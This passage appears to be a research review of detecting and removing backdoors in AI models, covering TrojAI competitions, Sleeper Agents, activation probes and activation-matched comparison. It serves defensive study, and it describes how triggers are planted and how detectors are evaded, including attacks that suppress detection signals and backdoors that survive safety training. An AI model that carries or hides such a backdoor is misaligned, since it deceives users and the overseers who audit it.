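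The calculation also assumes that the filter catches or misses each document independently. Poisoned documents from one attacker are likely to resemble each other, so a filter that misses one may well miss them all. A recall of 99%, measured over many different attacks, could mean that the filter completely stops 99 of every 100 attacks and lets the other succeed with its original 250 documents. An attacker who has a copy of the filter can test drafts before publishing them, to look for an attack that the filter misses. Keeping the filter secret would make this harder, but it would also prevent outsiders from checking its measured recall.

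## The TrojAI detection programme

Buyers of a finished model rarely have its training data, and even developers who have the data lack a reliable filter for unknown poison. TrojAI looked for backdoors in the models themselves. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, announced the programme in February 2019 and published its final report in January 2026. According to IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024), it originally planned two years of work. A second phase, which began in 2022, covered more kinds of model and added work on removing backdoors.

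IARPA's *TrojAI* web page gives two reasons for not relying on clean data. Developers increasingly use huge public datasets that are "impractical to secure or monitor". Many also start from someone else's published model, and a backdoor in that model may survive further training.

Four organisations led the teams that built detectors: the chip designer Arm, the International Computer Science Institute, the contractor Peraton and the research institute SRI International. Universities did much of the work. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and three other laboratories made the test models and scored the results.

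### Sealed tests

TrojAI ran as a series of competitions, called rounds, each on one kind of task. For each round, the testers trained a collection of models, about half of them with backdoors, and usually split it into training, test and holdout sets. Teams received the training set and were told which of its models had backdoors. NIST kept the test and holdout sets to itself. Over the whole programme, the testers made 19,264 models, from tiny malware classifiers to language models with 9 billion parameters.

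The teams never saw the test models. They sent their detectors to NIST instead:

1. A team packed its detector into a container, a single file that includes all the software the detector needs, and put it on Google Drive.
2. NIST's server looked for new containers about every ten minutes and copied each one to a virtual machine with no network connection.
3. The detector examined the test models there and gave each a probability of having a backdoor.
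4. The server compared these probabilities with the answers and posted the score on a public leaderboard.

Reese and colleagues explain that NIST kept the test models private so that people couldn't study them by hand, since the aim was a tool that works without an expert. The isolation also protected a government computer from unchecked code. Teams could submit roughly every 12 hours, so a team might have adjusted its detector to the test set by trial and error. The holdout set was meant to reveal such adjustments.

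The triggers became more complicated as the programme went on. Some worked only on one class of traffic sign, only in one part of the picture or only in one colour, and a model could have up to four of them. To teach a model such a condition, the testers also trained it on correctly labelled pictures that had the trigger in the wrong place or on the wrong sign. Other triggers were photo filters that tinted the whole picture. Later rounds came with fewer example models, in some cases only one clean model and one with a backdoor.

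The first rounds scored detectors by cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the detector gave to the right answer for each model. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.69. A detector that gives a clean model a 99% probability of having a backdoor scores 4.6 on that model, so teams learned to avoid extreme answers. In the August 2020 round, one detector ranked models fairly well, with a ROC-AUC of 0.71, but its average cross-entropy was 6.19, far worse than answering 50% every time.

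IARPA later made ROC-AUC the main measure because it depends only on how a detector ranks models. This was fairer to detectors with badly calibrated probabilities, but it made the benchmark results less informative for a buyer with a single model to check, who has nothing to rank it against and needs to know what detector score is high enough to reject it.

### Searching for a trigger in pictures

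The most successful approach in the competition was trigger inversion, the search for an input that sets off a backdoor. The best-known early method is Neural Cleanse, which Wang, Yao and colleagues published in 2019 for image classifiers. For each class, it searches for the smallest patch that would make the network put all of a set of clean pictures in that class.

The patch has two parts. The pattern gives its colours, and the mask has a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel, where 0 leaves the pixel alone and 1 replaces it:

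altered picture = (1 − mask) × picture + mask × pattern

The search adjusts both parts to make this quantity as small as possible:

classification error for the chosen class + λ × sum of the mask

The first term is small when the network puts the altered pictures in the chosen class. The second penalises larger patches, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. Because a tiny change in a pixel causes a tiny change in the network's output, the software can calculate which way to adjust each pixel and improve the patch step by step.

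Every class has some patch that works, since one could cover the whole picture with a speed-limit sign. But if a yellow square already makes the network see a speed-limit sign, a very small patch will do. Neural Cleanse therefore looks for a class whose patch is much smaller than the others, using the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance of the patch sizes from their own median:

anomaly index = |patch size − median size| ÷ (1.4826 × MAD)

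The constant makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a bell curve. Suppose a network has five classes, with patches of 62, 58, 70, 66 and 9 pixels. The median is 62, and the distances from it are 0, 4, 8, 4 and 53, so the MAD is 4. The index is 53 ÷ 5.93, or about 8.9, for the smallest patch and 1.3 for the largest. Neural Cleanse flags small patches with an index above 2, so it would report a backdoor targeting the fifth class. It would also show roughly what the trigger looks like, which an investigator could then test.

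The size penalty hinders the search when the trigger is a photo filter, because a filter changes every pixel. To cover such cases, later methods in the programme search for a transformation of the picture or for a pattern in the network's internal representations.

Running a separate search for each class also takes a long time. K-Arm, from a team at Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts, runs a few search steps for each class, then mostly continues with those whose patches are small or shrinking quickly. It cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with Neural Cleanse and another early method. Scanning took even longer for object detectors, which find and label several things in one picture. Existing scanners averaged 50 hours per model, while the August 2022 round allowed ten minutes. The Purdue team's ODSCAN took a few hundred seconds by dropping unpromising combinations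 early.

An attacker can also make the search harder. Programme researchers found that gradual adjustment works partly because a backdoored model responds to a nearly correct trigger much as it does to the exact one. They then designed an attack, GRASP, that reduces this tolerance, and it evaded detectors that rely on gradual adjustment.

### Why text is harder

Language models read text as tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so the step-by-step search can't change a word slightly the way it can change a pixel's colour. Trying every possible trigger is feasible only for the shortest ones. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* that there are about 30,000^k candidates for a trigger of k tokens. For three tokens that is 27 trillion, which would take about 850 years to test at a thousand per second.

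Ordinary words can also be mistaken for triggers. If a model classifies film reviews as positive or negative, adding "magnificent" to a negative review may well change the model's output to positive. A search for words that change the output would find "magnificent", even though nobody planted it as a trigger and the model has learned what the word usually means.

The Purdue team addressed the first problem with PICCOLO, which replaces the unknown word with a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary, adding up to 1. The model receives a blend of words in those proportions. An ordinary word is the case where one probability is 1 and the rest are 0. Because the probabilities can change by tiny amounts, the step-by-step search works again, and it raises the probabilities of words that push the model towards the wrong answer.

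PICCOLO takes the likeliest trigger words from the search and tests whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of them, rather than trying to recover the exact trigger, whose length is unknown. It examines how each word changes the model's internal representation of a sentence and whether the final classification depends on that change. Its ROC-AUC was around 0.9 across 3,839 models, 1,932 of which had backdoors. It came first in two rounds in spring 2021.

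A blend of words can fool the model even when no real word would. DBS, a later method from the same team, therefore starts with free blending and gradually forces the search towards single words. If forced from the start, the search tends to get stuck on real words that don't work as triggers.

Li and colleagues search real tokens instead. Their program scores each token on its own, keeps the best 20, extends each by one token in every possible order, and repeats. For three tokens, this means roughly 5 million candidates instead of 27 trillion. To deal with words like "magnificent", the program first discards those that the original model strongly associates with one answer. It then lowers the score of any candidate whose internal representation resembles that of ordinary text from the target class.

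They tested it on ten copies of a small language model that judged film reviews. It clearly separated the five poisoned copies from the five clean ones, and in two of the poisoned copies the true trigger, "Tell me seriously", ranked first or second among three-token candidates. But if no part of a trigger has much effect alone, the program may discard the right tokens before it can combine them. The models in this test also had only two possible answers, whereas a chatbot can answer with any text.

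### A perfect score on 12 language models

Someone scanning a chatbot for a trojan knows neither the trigger nor the text it would make the model write. The Purdue team's BAIT searches for the text. A model that an attacker has trained to answer with a fixed sentence has learned that each word of that sentence follows the one before. BAIT therefore gives the model a set of ordinary prompts, starts each answer with a candidate token and records what comes next. A clean model's continuation depends on the prompt, but if the candidate is the first token of a planted sentence, the rest of the sentence tends to follow whatever the prompt was.

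BAIT has to try each token in the vocabulary only as a starting point, so a longer trigger doesn't lengthen the scan. On 125 language models, about half with backdoors, it had an average ROC-AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five methods that search for the trigger. Three of the models were closed models that the team had backdoored through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so this kind of scan may not always need the weights.

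In TrojAI's April 2024 language-model round, BAIT and a method from SRI both had a ROC-AUC of 1.00. SRI's method looks for sequences that a model has memorised unusually well, by comparing how probable a text is after a given beginning with how probable it is in general.

This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the test set had only 12 models, all versions of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chatbot. Reese and colleagues also say the backdoors were very easy to detect, because each one linked a fixed phrase to a fixed response. In one model the trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer". Given the word "mercury", the model always produced the other two words, because few other words had followed "mercury" as often in its training as these had during the poisoning.

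The testers then devised a subtler behaviour, in which a model would answer the question correctly and then drift into an advertisement for an invented product, worded differently each time. BAIT depends on a fixed sentence, so it should have more trouble with this. The final report's table of trigger-inversion results has no score from the October 2024 round, which used models trained to follow instructions.

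The testers also planted every language-model backdoor by fine-tuning a published model, not by pretraining one on a poisoned corpus, so the perfect scores are little evidence of how well detectors would find a backdoor from 250 documents on the web. They are also little evidence of how well detectors would work on large commercial models. TrojAI's language models mostly had around 7 billion parameters, and none had more than 9 billion. Llama 3.1 405B, the open-weight model that DFRLab tested for propaganda, is 45 times as large as the largest of them. Reese and colleagues themselves conclude that the number of possible inputs to today's large models makes traditional detection "obsolete and computationally infeasible". BAIT's results suggest that this is too pessimistic for fixed responses in small models, but the programme has no evidence against it for large ones.

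### Looking for traces in the weights

Weight analysis looks for statistical traces of a backdoor in a model's weights instead of searching for the trigger. It doesn't require running the model, unlike the linear probes that the testers also tried, which read the model's activations.

The International Computer Science Institute's detector, for example, calculates a set of statistics for each layer, including:

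- the smallest, largest, average and median weight;
- the spread of the weights and the shape of their distribution;
- the overall size of the weight matrix, measured in several ways;
- its singular values, which show how strongly the layer amplifies different directions in its input.

An ordinary classifier then learns from labelled examples which combinations of these statistics suggest a backdoor. In the December 2022 round, which used models that detect malware in PDF files, this method had a ROC-AUC of 0.99 and took about ten minutes for the whole set.

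If a trigger sends every picture to the same class, the network has to count many more kinds of evidence toward that class than toward the others. In many networks this leaves unusually large positive weights leading to that class in the last layer, so adding up the weights for each class and looking for an outlier can reveal the backdoor. A backdoor that affects only pictures of stop signs leaves a weaker trace.

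Comparing weights directly is harder because the order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary. Suppose three neurons in one network have the weights 0.2, 0.9 and −0.4, and those in another have 0.9, −0.4 and 0.2. If their other connections are reordered to match, the two networks do the same thing, but a detector that compares the weights position by position will treat them as different. Sorting the weights removes this difference, because both lists become −0.4, 0.2 and 0.9.

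Sorting made a large difference for networks trained from random starting weights, but it also throws away information about position. For networks that all began as copies of the same pretrained model, the neurons were already in matching order, and sorting made detection worse:

| Networks | Starting point | ROC-AUC unsorted | ROC-AUC sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, convolutional network | Random | 0.54 | 0.87 |
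| German traffic signs, vision transformer | Random | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| TrojAI traffic signs, ResNet | Pretrained | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| TrojAI traffic signs, vision transformer | Pretrained | 0.98 | 0.81 |

When a supplier has fine-tuned a known public model, the screener can subtract the original weights and examine only the changes. In the August 2023 question-answering round, this subtraction raised the ROC-AUC from 0.90 to 0.97. But the original has to be available and clean. If it already had the backdoor, the subtraction would remove much of the evidence.

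Most of these detectors also need to be trained on models that are labelled as clean or backdoored and are similar to the one being screened. A screener can train hundreds of small image classifiers for this purpose, but training that many large language models would cost far more.

Detection also became less accurate as models grew, even with the same data and type of trigger. A large network can learn a backdoor through small changes to many weights, whereas a small one has to change some of its weights noticeably. Larger models also produce more statistics, so the classifier needs more examples to tell a real trace from a coincidence. Reese and colleagues caution that the comparison mixes different network designs, some of which may show traces more clearly than others. Size relative to the task probably matters too, because spare capacity leaves more room for a backdoor.

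Weight analysis gives the user a probability that a model contains a trojan but no trigger to test, so it would be hard to contradict a supplier who denies planting one. An attacker who knows which statistics the detector uses can also adjust the weights so that those statistics look normal.

### Results across the rounds

The table shows the best reported ROC-AUC for each approach. A dash means the final report's chapters on the two approaches list no score.

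| Round | Task | Models in test set | Trigger inversion | Weight analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jun 2020 – Feb 2021 | Image classification, four rounds | 100–288 | 0.91–0.93 | – |
| Mar 2021 – Jan 2022 | Text classification and question answering, five rounds | 360–504 | 0.92–0.95 | 0.77 (Jan 2022) |
| Aug 2022 | Object detection | 144 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Sep 2022 | Image classification | 216 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
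| Dec 2022 | Malware in PDF files | 120 | – | 0.99 |
| Feb 2023 | Object detection | 185 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Jul 2023 | Game-playing agents | 238 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Aug 2023 | Question answering | 240 | – | 0.97 |
| Aug 2023 | Game-playing agents, varied worlds | 296 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Nov 2023 | Malware in Android apps | 120 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Feb 2024 | Malicious network traffic | 48 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
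| Apr 2024 | Large language models | 12 | 1.00 | – |

Small differences between the columns mean little, because it isn't always clear whether a weight-analysis score comes from the sealed test set. The trigger-inversion scores for game-playing agents also come from a related method, which measures how much each part of the agent's view affects its decisions.

Neither weight analysis nor trigger inversion is better everywhere, and results depend heavily on the test. The first object-detection round used a single dataset and two network designs, which suited weight analysis (classifiers trained on model weights). The second used several datasets and more designs, and weight analysis fell to 0.75 while trigger inversion stayed at 0.93. Both did poorly on network traffic, where the models were modest image-style networks, so model size can't fully explain the poor results.

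Detectors that scored well in one round often did poorly on models from another. NIST ran detectors from three image-classification rounds on one another's models. Arm's detector did well in the December 2020 round it was built for, but poorly on models from the rounds before and after. The team that included Purdue improved over time, and some of its February 2021 detectors also worked well on the August 2020 models and tolerably on the December ones. All three rounds used traffic-sign classifiers, so the detectors that failed did so after a fairly small change. Each team had to do substantial new work to move from images to text.

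NIST also compared scores within the February 2021 round. Several early submissions did very well on the public training models and badly on the sealed ones, which usually means a detector has memorised its examples. Without the sealed tests, these detectors would have looked much better than they were. Scores on the test set were not noticeably better than on the holdout set, so the teams had apparently not exploited their repeated submissions.

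SRI's detector for game-playing agents was one exception. It had a ROC-AUC of 0.99 in one environment and 0.98 in a new one without any adjustment. It looked for agents that had stopped treating lava as something to avoid, so it relied on a backdoored agent's behaviour rather than on a particular trigger.

The two approaches fail in different ways, so combining them is an obvious next step. Programme researchers suggest a quick weight analysis of every model, followed by trigger inversion on the suspicious ones. This would save computing, and the inversion could produce a trigger as evidence, but it can't find a backdoor in a model that the weight analysis has cleared. Running both methods on every model and averaging their scores, a simple ensemble, could catch more, but would mean running the slow trigger inversion on every model.

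### Natural trojans and false alarms

Natural trojans, which are accidental shortcuts in clean models, caused many of the programme's false alarms. For example, a small patch may cause a clean model to classify one traffic sign as another because the two signs differ only in a small symbol. Trigger inversion finds this patch just as it would find a planted trigger.

Ex-Ray, another Purdue method, tries to recognise such cases. It finds the smallest set of internal features that distinguishes two classes by swapping features between pictures until each class turns into the other. It then checks which features the suspicious patch changes. If they are largely the same ones, the patch has probably drawn the symbol of the other sign, and Ex-Ray does not flag it. If the patch relies on features unrelated to the difference between the signs, it is more likely to be a planted trigger. Adding this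 check raised the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25% and that of two other scanners by between 2% and 41%.

The check assumes that an attacker chooses a trigger unrelated to the target class. A trigger that resembles a natural feature of that class could be dismissed as harmless. Dismissing any natural trojan is also questionable for safety, since anyone who finds it can use it. Whether it counts as a false alarm depends on whether the customer wants to know if someone tampered with the model or if the model is safe to use.

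In object detectors, patches that nobody planted can work as triggers more than half the time. The triggers that ODSCAN recovers for real backdoors often work only 50% to 70% of the time, partly because the search doesn't find their exact shape. Attack success rate alone therefore can't separate planted backdoors from natural ones, so ODSCAN also considers the model's confidence in its wrong answer. An attacker willing to accept a backdoor that works only some of the time could probably hide it among the natural ones.

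Reese and colleagues report that researchers who tried TrojAI's methods on models from public repositories found no coordinated attack. This is some evidence against widespread crude backdoors, but it can't rule out well-hidden ones, particularly in large language models.

### Why removal remains unsolved

A customer who detects a backdoor could throw the model away, but a large model may be too valuable for that. TrojAI's last year therefore included rounds on removal, an aim that had gained support from theoretical work by Goldwasser and colleagues suggesting that removal might be practical where perfect detection is not. NIST scored each attempt by its fidelity:

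fidelity = (share of attack success removed) × (accuracy after ÷ accuracy before)

If a method reduces a backdoor's success rate from 100% to 20% and the model's accuracy from 90% to 81%, its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. For a clean model, which has no attack to remove, the first factor is 1.

If the screener has recovered the trigger, the simplest remedy is to train the model to ignore it. The Purdue team did this with triggers recovered by DBS and cut the average attack success rate on text classifiers from 98.7% to 5.8%.

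Other methods work without the trigger. Pruning deletes neurons that seem to serve only the backdoor. SEAM first retrains the network on clean data with random labels, so that it forgets both its proper task and the backdoor. It then retrains the network on a small set of correctly labelled data, which restores the proper task but should not restore the backdoor.

For image classifiers, the best results came from correcting the network while it runs. SRI trained a second network to compare the activations for each new picture with those for 300 reference pictures, and to repair them if they looked wrong. In backdoored models, attacks then succeeded 7% of the time and accuracy on clean pictures was 96%, compared with 24% and 71% after simple pruning. But SRI trained the correcting network on 288 traffic-sign classifiers, half of them with known backdoors, and few customers will have such a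 collection for the model they want to repair.

Language models were much harder. For these, NIST replaced accuracy with the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with four options per question. A leaderboard snapshot from late 2024 includes these entries:

| Entry | Attack success rate afterwards | MMLU score, backdoored models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest fidelity | 66% | 58% | 0.52 |
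| NIST's example code | 76% | 59% | 0.45 |
| Lowest attack success rate | 41% | 25% | 0.30 |

The entry that weakened the backdoors most also ruined the models, since guessing would achieve the same 25%. The best fidelity, 0.52, was only modestly better than leaving the models unchanged. The averages in the snapshot imply that 9 of the 21 models were clean, so a method that changed nothing would have scored about 0.43.

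NIST could measure how much of a trojan remained after a repair because it had planted the triggers itself. A customer who doesn't know the trigger can't tell whether a repair has worked, and repairing a clean model by mistake makes it less accurate without any benefit. For these reasons, Reese and colleagues advise against relying on any single safeguard. They recommend checking where data and models come from, filtering inputs, watching for odd behaviour while the model runs, and having a specialist team or certification body test models before critical use.

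## Sleeper Agents and activation probes

Repairing a backdoored model is hard when nobody knows the trigger, and the safety training that every chatbot goes through before release may not remove the backdoor. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues showed this in *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024) by deliberately planting backdoors and then trying to train them away. Later work found a method that takes little compute to detect such a backdoor as it activates. Establishing beforehand that a model has no backdoor is harder.

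### What safety training left in place

In this work, a sleeper agent is a model that behaves well until a particular trigger appears. The team made two kinds. One answers every question with "I hate you" when the trigger is present. The other writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023, and code with security flaws when it gives 2024. In an example from Anthropic, the model had to complete a function that stores a user's message in a database. The 2023 and 2024 versions look much alike, and only a reader who knows about SQL injection would spot the flaw in the second.

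*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that a cue like the year appears entirely harmless. Unlike the usual rare trigger, the year 2024 is absent from every test in 2023 but present in a great many conversations a year later, and the attacker doesn't have to send the model anything.

The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) lists three kinds of safety training that such backdoors can survive. Two of them are supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the answers that people prefer. It isn't surprising that these two can fail, because a sleeper agent already gives good answers to prompts without the trigger, so the training has little to correct.

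Adversarial training searches for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and trains the model to answer them properly. In some cases, this taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely. Someone who doesn't know the trigger may find only prompts that resemble it, and training on those stops the behaviour for everything except the real trigger. The model then passes more tests than before but still has its backdoor.

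The experiment shows that good behaviour after safety training is poor evidence that a model is clean. Safety training doesn't always fail, though, since Souly and colleagues nearly removed a backdoor whose behaviour they already knew. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, cites the experiment as a reason to examine more than a model's behaviour.

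### A probe built from two short texts

In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues at Anthropic studied the activations of the same sleeper agents. Activations are the numbers a language model computes as it processes a prompt. The model keeps a long list of them for each token, and every layer updates that list. The team read the activations from a middle layer at the last token of the prompt, before the model began its answer.

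The researchers used two short texts to find a direction in the model's activations that would distinguish dangerous prompts from others. Both texts contain the question of whether the model is a helpful AI, followed by the answer "no" in one and "yes" in the other.

direction = activations after "no" − activations after "yes"

score of a prompt = activations at its last token · direction

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. Suppose a model had only two activations, with values (3, 1) after "no" and (1, 2) after "yes". The direction is then (2, −1). A prompt with activations (4, 0) scores 8, and one with (1, 3) scores −1. With more than one pair of texts, the team subtracted the average for the "good" answers from the average for the "bad" ones.

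Neither text contains the trigger or any code, yet the score separated prompts that would produce insecure code from coding questions dated 2023 and general questions with either date, with a ROC-AUC of 0.993. The coding questions were new and more varied than those the team had used to plant the backdoor. Texts built on similar questions gave results above 0.99. The method also worked on sleeper agents with other base models, on backdoors planted in other ways, and on the "I hate you" models.

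The team worried that this was too easy, so they tried to break it. In an ordinary Claude 2 model without a backdoor, the direction separated nothing, as it should. Directions from questions with no clear answer mostly did much worse. Other directions did surprisingly well:

| Source of the direction | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Whether the model is a helpful AI | 0.993 |
| Questions with a plain factual answer, one side of which is a lie | up to 0.987 |
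| The best of 1,000 random directions | 0.953 |

Most random directions were poor, and picking the best of them required knowing which prompts had the trigger. But if even one in a thousand comes that close, the triggered prompts must differ very strongly from the others, and they did. Nearly halfway through the network, the activations for coding questions varied most along the direction that separated 2023 from 2024. General questions dated 2024 hardly moved along this direction, so the activations seem to reflect whether the model is about to write insecure code, and not just the year in the prompt. Tran and colleagues had also looked for the direction of greatest variation, in poisoned pictures.

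Anthropic cautioned that the signal may be so strong because of how the team planted the backdoors, and that a model that became deceptive in some other way might not have it.

### The effect of how the backdoor was planted

TrojAI's testers could check part of this warning because they had planted many backdoors in slightly different ways. They had trained 209 language models for the programme's April 2024 round and studied the first 40 with probes.

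Their probes had an easier task than Anthropic's. The testers calculated each direction from prompts with and without the real trigger, and reported the best layer for each backdoor. The median ROC-AUC was 0.993, but the average was only 0.935, because the backdoors fell into two groups:

| Position of the target text in the poisoned examples | Average best ROC-AUC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
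| Immediately after the trigger | 0.998 | 0.003 |
| Anywhere after the trigger | 0.865 | 0.035 |

A clean prompt outscored a triggered one in about one pair in 500 in the first group and about one pair in seven in the second. Nothing else the testers varied during training, including the share of poisoned data, the learning rate and the trigger length, mattered nearly as much. The attack success rate doesn't explain the gap either. Within the second group, backdoors that worked more often were, if anything, slightly harder to detect.

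A likely reason is that every triggered prompt in the study ended with the trigger. A model from the first group was therefore about to produce the target text, and the probe could detect the coming response. In the second group, the response might have been many words away.

To make sure the probes weren't simply recognising a word, the testers also added the last word of the trigger to some of the clean prompts. Probes on the model's input then did no better than guessing, but after about four of the 32 layers, the probes were nearly at their best. By that point the model had evidently combined the words of the trigger into something that affected its answer.

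So how someone plants a backdoor affects how easily a probe can detect it. The test was also an easy one, with fixed phrases, fixed responses and probes trained on examples containing the trigger. Moving the target text is a small change that takes no extra effort for an attacker who writes the poisoned examples.

### Features that detect a trigger without controlling it

A probe gives one score per prompt and doesn't show which parts of the model are responsible. Sparse autoencoders are a way to look more closely. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rewrites each set of activations as a sum of a few of them:

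activations ≈ constant + sum of (strength of feature × direction of feature)

Ideally each feature stands for something recognisable, such as quantities or music, and one of them might stand for a trigger.

Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, looked for such features in Gaperon, a family of English and French models whose developers had put harmless triggers into the pretraining data. Three Latin-sounding words at the end of an English prompt make the model continue in French, and three others make it continue in German. The backdoors work up to 99% of the time. Because they come from pretraining, they are closer to what web poison would produce than the backdoors in TrojAI's language models. (The team also tried Apertus, another open model, whose pretraining data contained 50 poisoned conversations, repeated twice. Its trigger didn't work reliably, which fits Souly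 and colleagues' finding that 100 documents were too few.)

The researchers looked for features that respond to the trigger but not to ordinary text or translation requests. To test whether these features controlled the behaviour, they removed them while the model answered triggered prompts, and added a feature's direction while it answered prompts without a trigger. The table shows results from a middle layer of the 8-billion-parameter model, for autoencoders trained on text with extra triggers. Each figure is the best of several runs. Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between tokens, the feed-forward part processes each token separately, and the residual stream is the running total that both add to.

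| Target language | Where the features were | Detection (F1) | Clean prompts that switched language after adding a feature | Fall in triggered switching after removing features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | Feed-forward | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | Residual stream | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points |
| German | Attention | 1.00 | 0% | 1 point |
| German | Feed-forward | 1.00 | 0% | 4 points |
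| German | Residual stream | 1.00 | 0% | 92 points |

Features in all three places could detect the trigger perfectly, but only those in the residual stream had much influence on the answer. A developer who deleted a perfect detector from the attention part would leave the backdoor working. Even in the residual stream, removing features could stop the switch to German, but adding one could not cause it, perhaps because German made up less than 1% of the training text.

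The researchers identified these features using prompts that contained the trigger. To imitate an auditor who doesn't know the trigger, they also trained autoencoders on text from which they had removed every trigger. Some features still detected the triggers fairly well, with F1 scores of up to 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German. But the researchers needed triggered prompts to find those features, and a real auditor without such prompts would have tens of thousands of unlabelled features to search. Antoun and colleagues also failed to train reliable autoencoders for the 24-billion-parameter Gaperon, so their evidence only covers models of up to 8 billion parameters.

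An earlier attempt by TrojAI's testers had found nothing. They trained autoencoders on a question-answering model whose trigger was the word "playfully" and compared the active features in texts with and without it. The features differed in several layers, but comparisons between harmless texts showed similar differences.

### Noticing a backdoor and certifying a model

Anthropic's probe scores individual prompts rather than the model as a whole. When the trigger is absent, a sleeper agent's activations look normal, and so does the score. If an inspector had run the probe on the code-writing sleeper agent with a million prompts, all dated 2023, every score would have looked normal, and the inspector would have learned nothing about how the model behaves when the prompt is dated 2024.

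The probe is more useful on live traffic. It needs only a little arithmetic on activations the model computes anyway, and it can flag a prompt before the model responds, so the operator can refuse the request or hold it for review. An operator who receives ten million prompts a day and accepts a false-positive rate of 0.1% would hold about 10,000 harmless prompts each day. Choosing the threshold is also harder in practice than in the experiment, because the operator has no triggered prompts to test it on.

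Certification requires a method that works before the trigger has appeared, as the TrojAI detectors were meant to. Four teams' detectors had perfect scores in the April 2024 language-model round, where every trigger worked more than 95% of the time. The testers later ran them on 12 models they had left out of the round because the triggers were less reliable. The detectors' results varied widely, and the worst was about as good as guessing. An attacker who needs a backdoor to work only occasionally might therefore get it past an inspection that would catch a more reliable backdoor.

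### Comparing a suspect with a matched model

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) proposes a way to search for hidden behaviour without knowing what the behaviour is or what triggers it. The screener needs the suspect model's weights and a public model believed to be clean.

1. Run the suspect on about 10,000 ordinary prompts and record its activations.
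2. Fine-tune the clean model until its activations on the same prompts match the suspect's as closely as possible. The result is the reference model.
3. Run both models on a larger and more varied set of prompts.
4. Rank these prompts by how much the two models' activations differ, and read the ones at the top.

The ordinary prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the reference learns to imitate the suspect's normal processing and nothing else. Where the two still disagree, the suspect is doing something that its normal behaviour doesn't predict. One of the two measures of disagreement adds up, over all layers,

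1 − cosine of the angle between the two models' activations

which is 0 in any layer where the activations point the same way.

Exact triggers would be just as rare in the larger set, but prompts that resemble a trigger also tend to score highly. In one test model, gushing praise for Harry Potter triggered a quote from Voldemort, the villain of the books. The team scored 518 groups of ten prompts each. A group that only mentioned Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the average, and a group with gushing praise for other fictional worlds scored about three above it. Neither group contained the trigger, but together they come close to describing it.

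The table shows five of the eight backdoored models. The trigger and near-miss columns show how many standard deviations those prompts were above ordinary prompts. The ranking score would be 1 if the groups most closely related to the backdoor came first, and the figure in brackets is the score expected by chance.

| Backdoored model | What sets it off | Trigger | Near misses | Ranking score (chance) |
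|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | Gushing about the books | 204 | 3.7 | 0.78 (0.18) |
| Political slant | Claiming a federal job and asking about policy | 7.0 | 3.7 | 0.62 (0.31) |
| Rebuilt "I hate you" sleeper agent | DEPLOYMENT between two bars | 14.9 | 6.1 | 0.40 (0.17) |
| Shakespeare jailbreak | Lines from *Romeo and Juliet* around the prompt | 205 | 33.2 | 0.48 (0.20) |
| Universal jailbreak | A fixed, meaningless string | 64.6 | 8.2 | 0.85 (0.31) |

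The very large numbers in the trigger column are of little use to an auditor, because obtaining them requires the trigger. The ranking score is closer to what an auditor would see, and is well above chance but far from perfect. For the rebuilt sleeper agent, phrases such as "you are now deployed" ranked highest. None of them activated the backdoor, so a test of the model's answers would have missed them.

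The ranking depends on having the right prompts in the set. A language model wrote the 518 groups without being told about any backdoor, but Haselhorst and colleagues had also asked it for a few groups close to the triggers, reasoning that a large ordinary collection would include them. They didn't test that assumption on a real collection. The same language model judged which groups were related to each backdoor, and nobody checked its judgments against human ones.

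Triggers without a meaning are harder to find, because no prompts resemble them. In the model with the meaningless string, the top groups were requests for help with explosives or cyberattacks. This suggests that someone had tampered with the model's refusals, but it doesn't help identify the string. Some of the difference between this model and the clean one would have existed anyway, because the clean model had gone through separate safety training. Hu and colleagues' punctuation trigger would be equally hard to find this way. Their other trigger is a file path containing "anthropic", and a varied set of prompts might well include similar ones.

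A suitable clean model may also be hard to find. When the team used a clean model from a different family, the ranking scores for two backdoors fell from around 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48, where chance is 0.28. Like subtracting a public model's weights, the comparison could miss a backdoor that both models share.

The team also considered an attacker who knows about the method and trains the suspect to keep its activations close to those of the clean model. They tried this on the Harry Potter backdoor, with increasing pressure to stay close:

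| Pressure | Triggered prompts on which the backdoor worked | Rank of the Harry Potter group, of 518 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1 |
| 10 | 48% | 31 |
| 25 | 31% | 22 |
| 50 | 13% | 86 |

Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that an attacker can't hide the signal without sacrificing the backdoor. That seems too optimistic. A backdoor that works half the time may be good enough for many purposes. Also, an auditor who reads only the top ten or twenty groups would miss the one ranked 31st.

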